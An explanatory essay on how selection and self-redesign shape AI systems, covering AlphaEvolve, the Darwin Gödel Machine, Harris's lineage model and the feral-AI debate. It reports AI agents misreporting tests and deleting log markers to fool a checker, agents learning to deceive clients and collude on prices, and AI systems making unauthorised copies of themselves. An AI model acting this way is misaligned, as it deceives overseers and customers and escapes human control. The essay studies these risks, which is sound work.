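The evidence from other animals is mixed. As far as anyone knows, no animal tries to maximise its inclusive fitness, so evolution seems normally to produce goals that differ from the selection criterion. Most animals still behave in ways that serve their fitness reasonably well in familiar surroundings, but serious failures often follow a change in surroundings. For example, newly hatched sea turtles use light to find the sea, so they may crawl towards street lamps and die. Natural selection produced all these animals, however, so they do not show how often gradient descent would have similar results.

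The claim that training will *usually* produce a different goal therefore depends on other arguments. Hubinger and colleagues point out that many objectives may fit the same training data, while only a few would match the intended objective in new situations. But these objectives need not be equally likely. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, yet neural networks tend to learn simple ones. Hubinger and colleagues expect some unintended objectives to be simpler than the intended one. That is plausible for a reward with complicated rules, but less so when a language model already has a concept close to what its developers want.

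### Whether abilities will jump

Human abilities increased slowly for millions of years and then very quickly over the last few thousand. People who expect a "sharp left turn" argue that evolution produced the human brain, which then gained abilities through learning faster than selection could add them. They expect AI training to produce a similar learner inside the AI system. If it did, developers might have little time to discover that the system's old goals had new effects.

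Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn disappears when they die, whereas humans can pass some of it on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what is learned from these updates, and each update is worth as much as a generation of selection, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. These assumptions are very rough, but even if the result were too high by a factor of 1,000, culture would still be about 100 times as fast.

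Pope argues that AI training has no comparable source of sudden gains. Developers already put most of their computing into training large networks, and they keep the results. An AI project would be in a comparable position to evolution only if it used billions of times more computing on short-lived inner learners than on the process that designed them, and then deleted each learner. He still thinks AI could advance very quickly in other ways, for example by helping with AI research.

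One weakness in this account is that animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. If passing on more would have been so valuable, it is surprising that evolution did not expand this kind of learning much earlier.

Another explanation for the human jump is that culture began to evolve. Once ideas and techniques could spread between people, vary and compete, a second process of selection began, which produced advances such as farming and writing. On this account, the jump came from crossing a threshold, not merely from preserving what individuals had learned. AI could have its own threshold, even though developers already save what their models learn. Human history contains only one such jump, and researchers do not understand its cause well enough to predict whether AI will have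 one.

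## What changes when AI systems write the next generation

Random mutation changes a program without information about what the change will do. A language model trained on huge amounts of code can propose changes that are likely to work. An evolutionary search that uses such a model needs far fewer candidates, but the model's biases also influence what evolves. Harris's mathematical model extends this to AI systems that design their own successors.

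### Evolving programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user gives it a description of the problem and an initial program, usually a naive solution. The user normally also supplies an evaluator, which scores candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the cycle that follows:

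1. The system samples a parent program and a prompt from its stored collections.
2. A language model writes a modified version of the program.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. The system stores the new version if it works correctly and ranks among the best.

AlphaEvolve preserves some variety among the programs it stores, for example by keeping the best short program as well as the best long one, or by evolving several groups separately. If it stored only the highest-scoring programs, they would soon be near-copies of one another.

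One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by evolving a program that used gradient descent to search for such methods, so the result depended on both selection and gradients. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

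AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so this was a small case of an AI system helping to produce its successors. Other groups can now run similar searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

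The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in the same year, evolves coding agents. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent edits its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The parameters of the underlying language model never change.

One run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. The best agent solved 50% of a sample of real bug reports from SWE-bench, and the original solved 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The results were worse when each new agent had to descend from the latest one instead of any agent in the archive. They were also worse when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that better coding agents were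 better at improving coding agents.

### Why informed changes need fewer tests

Suppose an improvement requires three specific changes to a program, none of which helps without the others. If a random mutation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each change, only one candidate in a billion will have all three. At 1,000 candidates per generation, the search would need about a million generations. A language model that recognises the problem might write all three together in one attempt out of 100, which would produce about ten successes in the first generation.

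The figures in this example are invented, but AlphaEvolve's development suggests the same conclusion. Its predecessor, FunSearch, drew millions of samples from a smaller language model, whereas AlphaEvolve needed thousands. AlphaEvolve's prompts also contained more information, so the better model was not the only reason. In tests on two kinds of mathematical problem, Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small language model. They also got worse results when they gave the model the same initial program every time, so selection still contributed.

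Each informed change takes much more computation than a random one. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token edit, while a random mutation takes almost none. The extra computation is worthwhile when tests are slow or when random changes are very rarely improvements, as is usually the case in long programs. Another possible advantage is that an AI system could find code somebody else has written and add it to its own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

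Informed changes may also leave good solutions unexplored. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on cells with no connected path to the output. A language model trained on normal engineering would probably have removed them.

### The proposer's habits

A language model's bias in rewriting can change a population even without selection. Suppose that in each generation a model turns 20% of short prompts into long ones and 5% of long prompts into short ones. Without selection, 80% of prompts will eventually be long. If short prompts leave twice as many copies, the share of long prompts still settles at 37%, because rewriting keeps replacing the long prompts that selection removes. The token-market experiment included a neutral condition without payments to check for this kind of bias, and accuracy rose in that condition.

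Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the choice of model seems to have determined whether agents became more or less cooperative. The agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those based on GPT-4o, and did not increase reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5.

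The selection rule was the same for all three models, but the experiment had no condition without selection. It therefore cannot separate the effect of a model's habits in writing strategies from the effect of selection among those strategies. Either way, knowing the rule would not have been enough to predict the outcome.

### A tree of self-designed programs

Small random mutations can undo one another, so a biological population can return to an earlier design. Harris thinks this is a poor model of AI systems that redesign themselves, because a single redesign may change almost everything. He replaces the landscape of nearby genomes with an infinite branching tree, in which each program has some probability of designing each possible descendant and no line returns to an earlier point. People cannot choose which descendants a program proposes, but they set the program's fitness by deciding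 how much computing its descendants receive.

This model does not guarantee progress. A program might design a slightly worse successor, which designs an even worse one, and so on until fitness approaches zero. Selection can't prevent this if every program has only one possible successor, because there are no alternatives to select from.

Immediate fitness can also be misleading. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If they start equally common, A's line is three times as large as B's after one generation. B's line is larger after three generations, and about 170 times as large as A's after ten. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per generation its *lineage exponent*, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had ancestors that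 scored worse than their parents, so a search that discarded every such agent would not have found it.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value that any line can reach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

Locked copies preserve a good design when its other descendants are bad. Suppose a program has a fitness of 2, and 10% of its offspring are locked copies while the rest have a fitness of 0. Average fitness falls from 2 to 0.2 in the next generation. The offspring with a fitness of 0 leave no descendants, so the line would die out without the locked copies. One generation later, only locked copies remain and average fitness is back to 2.

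To see why the best programs take over, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 10, η is 10%, and some line of locked copies has a fitness of 9.8. We can compare this line with the rest, meaning everything except locked copies whose fitness is above 9.5. Even an unlocked program with a fitness of 10 adds only nine offspring to the rest, because a tenth of its offspring join the locked group. Locked copies in the rest have a fitness of at most 9.5. The rest therefore cannot grow by a factor of more than 9.5 per generation, and the locked line gains at least 3% on it each time. After 100 generations, the line has grown at least 22-fold relative to the rest. The same argument works for any threshold just below the maximum.

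The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and a locked line may go a long time before a good design appears. It also implies that nearly the whole population eventually consists of programs that only copy themselves. Under a weaker condition, in which every program has a chance η of producing a child at least as fit as itself, the population's mean fitness can keep rising and falling. With η at 10%, its long-run geometric average is only guaranteed to be at least 10% of the maximum.

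If fitness has no upper limit, locked copies do not prevent large numbers of bad programs from appearing repeatedly. A new program may be so successful that its descendants outnumber all earlier programs, even though most of those descendants are useless. In practice, a developer can impose a limit by capping how much computing power any program's descendants receive. Copying software accurately is easy, but ensuring that the copies keep receiving computing power when newer designs look more promising would be harder.

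### When deception adds to fitness

Fitness in Harris's model is what people reward, which may differ from what benefits them. He considers a case in which people reward both real capability and success at deceiving evaluators:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If capability can add at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 13, and an honest program can reach only 10. Under the same two conditions as before, average fitness approaches 13, so both contributions must approach their maximum. Selection therefore increases deception as well as capability, even though people control which programs reproduce.

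This result depends on the two traits being independent. Harris assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that a deceptive system is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Suppose instead that a program had to divide ten units of effort between the two traits. If each unit of deception added half as much fitness as a unit of capability, the fittest program would put all ten units into capability, but if it added twice as much as a unit of capability, all ten would go into deception.

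The evaluators also never improve in this model. If they caught and rejected most deceptive programs, deception would reduce fitness and selection would favour honesty, or deception they could not detect. Harris leaves out communication between AI systems and any change in their design strategy in response to people or rivals. His tree excludes merging code from separate lines, which programmers often do.

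Even if fitness and benefit to people were closely linked, high average fitness would not guarantee safety. If 99.99% of a million running programs were close to maximum fitness, 100 would not be. Those 100 might not matter if each could do only limited harm, but they would if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

### Tests without human judges

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of by human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by charming people. He accepts that reward hacking would continue, and claims only that such tests could remove selection for deceiving human evaluators.

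The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how an automatic test can fail. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not, so the researchers set up a search to reduce this behaviour. A program checked which tools the agents had used by looking for special markers in their logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers. The researchers found the trick because they had kept a record of each agent's changes.

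Automatic tests can also select for behaviour that looks like deception, as they did with Ofria's digital organisms. Replacing human judges with such tests removes one incentive to deceive, but people still need to check whether the tests measure what they want.

Writing a good test is also difficult. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months discovering the constraints they needed to guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They were working on mathematics, where it is often possible to verify an answer exactly. Developers have no comparable test for whether a system gives honest advice or will behave well in a situation nobody has tried. If they reward only what they can measure objectively, they may lose other qualities, as the token market lost accuracy. Harris's proposal probably suits tasks such as matrix multiplication best, where a correct answer is nearly all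 that people want.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

An AI agent can also change between tasks by rewriting its own instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated market for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client's business. Each agent had a private profile of its abilities, costs and limitations, but the client saw only what the agents said. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor, which read the private profiles and counted false claims. The auditor's judgements agreed closely with those of human reviewers.

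The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Before any revision, and with no mention of deception in their instructions, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions and averaged more than three per session. Explicit permission to deceive raised the range to 90% to 98% but had little effect on their success. They won 0% to 12% of contracts with permission and 2% to 10% without it.

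After a bidding session, each agent reviewed what both sides had said and who had won, drew a lesson, and rewrote its instructions. Some agents received no guidance about what lesson to draw, some were told to favour honesty, and others were encouraged to mislead. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and GPT-5's reached 46%. Qwen also made more false claims, and a larger share of its messages contained them.

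Ying and colleagues report that agents drifted towards deception even without guidance, and that deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones on new tasks. Exaggerating its abilities can help an agent with almost any client, whereas an honest bid depends on what the agent can offer.

The paper goes too far in calling deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and no population of agents competed to be copied. In the Price equation, the whole change therefore belongs to the transmission term. The experiment shows what these models learn from one session of competition, but it does not show where many generations of selection would end.

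Nearly every session had also contained false claims from the start, and revision seems to have made the deception more effective. The low initial win rates suggest that the agents under test usually had the weaker offer, in which case they had little chance of winning honestly.

Real clients may check claims or stop dealing with suppliers who mislead them. Suppose honest agents win 12% of contracts and dishonest ones win 56%, and an agent caught lying pays a fine worth three contracts. Dishonest agents earn less than honest ones once the client catches more than about 26% of the liars it hires. A market that checks results could therefore reward very different instructions from one that does not.

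Competing agents may also learn to cooperate at the customer's expense. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two agents in a market. The agents used the guidance to coordinate their prices.

### Domesticated or feral

Some researchers fear that evolution among AI systems will escape human control. Dan Hendrycks argued this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, Hendrycks claims that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller and colleagues make the more limited claim that current methods are moving from breeding, where people control reproduction, towards an ecosystem, where AI systems spread by themselves.

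*The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, treats the difference between breeding and natural selection as a matter of degree. The more an intelligent planner directs a process, the less Darwinian it is, and the weaker the reason to expect selfish systems. The argument works well when the planners are people who want obedient machines. When AI systems design their successors, intelligence still directs the process, but less of it comes from people. How reassuring the argument is then depends on what the AI designers favour and how well people can judge the results.

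Boudry replied to the PNAS paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a commentary in PNAS. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the argument, he disputes the paper's use of the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. People chose the coding benchmarks that determined which agents had offspring, and no agent reproduced outside the experiment. He contrasts the Darwin Gödel Machine with Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Tierra evolved parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them, though it too was confined to computers that people controlled.

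Boudry is right on this point. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeding programme, because people control reproduction however inventive the agents are. But breeding can also produce harmful traits, so this control does not guarantee that the results are safe.

Müller and colleagues' second argument concerns the traits that people select. Farmers bred cattle for milk and wheat for grain, which made neither harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

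Chess is a weak comparison because the rules determine who has won, and a chess program gains nothing from understanding the people who test it. A system selected for success at office work might well benefit from influencing its evaluators. A breeder would ask how strongly ability correlates with controllability, which nobody has measured for AI systems. If the correlation is strongly negative, developers who hold controllability constant will lose much of the progress in ability, and competition would make that loss hard to accept.

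The two sides also disagree about what counts as control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and users may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Müller and colleagues think this is closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of farmers each bred their own crops. He accepts that such models can do harm, but attributes the harm to the people who select them. For preventing harm, the distinction matters mainly because it identifies people whose behaviour the law could change.

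In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Under Lewontin's principles, evolution also requires inherited differences that affect how well the copies spread.

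Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a deployed language model cannot deceive in the biological sense, because its future copies do not depend on whether it misleads anyone. Misleading someone in a single conversation often has no effect on future copies, but if developers keep the versions that users rate most highly, a tendency to mislead users can spread across versions. In Harris's model, this happens without any program having interests of its own. Boudry's better reply is that developers retrain models when they discover deception, which makes deception less successful. Whether selection favours deception then depends on how often developers miss it.

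If AI systems began reproducing without permission, attempts to remove them could favour those that were hardest to remove. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply equally fast. If one copy in a million is resistant at the start, resistant copies make up 11% of the population after three clean-ups and 86% after four. Removing every copy at once would prevent this, which is why Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over reproduction.

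Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be hard to eliminate, and he thinks it could plausibly be released at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is only partly reassuring, because a parasite can kill much of a population without wiping it out. Computer viruses are also much less capable than the systems that worry Müller and colleagues, though defenders would have capable AI systems too.

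The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory, and both support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both the model and the whole system around it. To be useful, it would have to establish who can make copies, what changes those copies inherit, and whether the copies that spread fastest are the ones people want.
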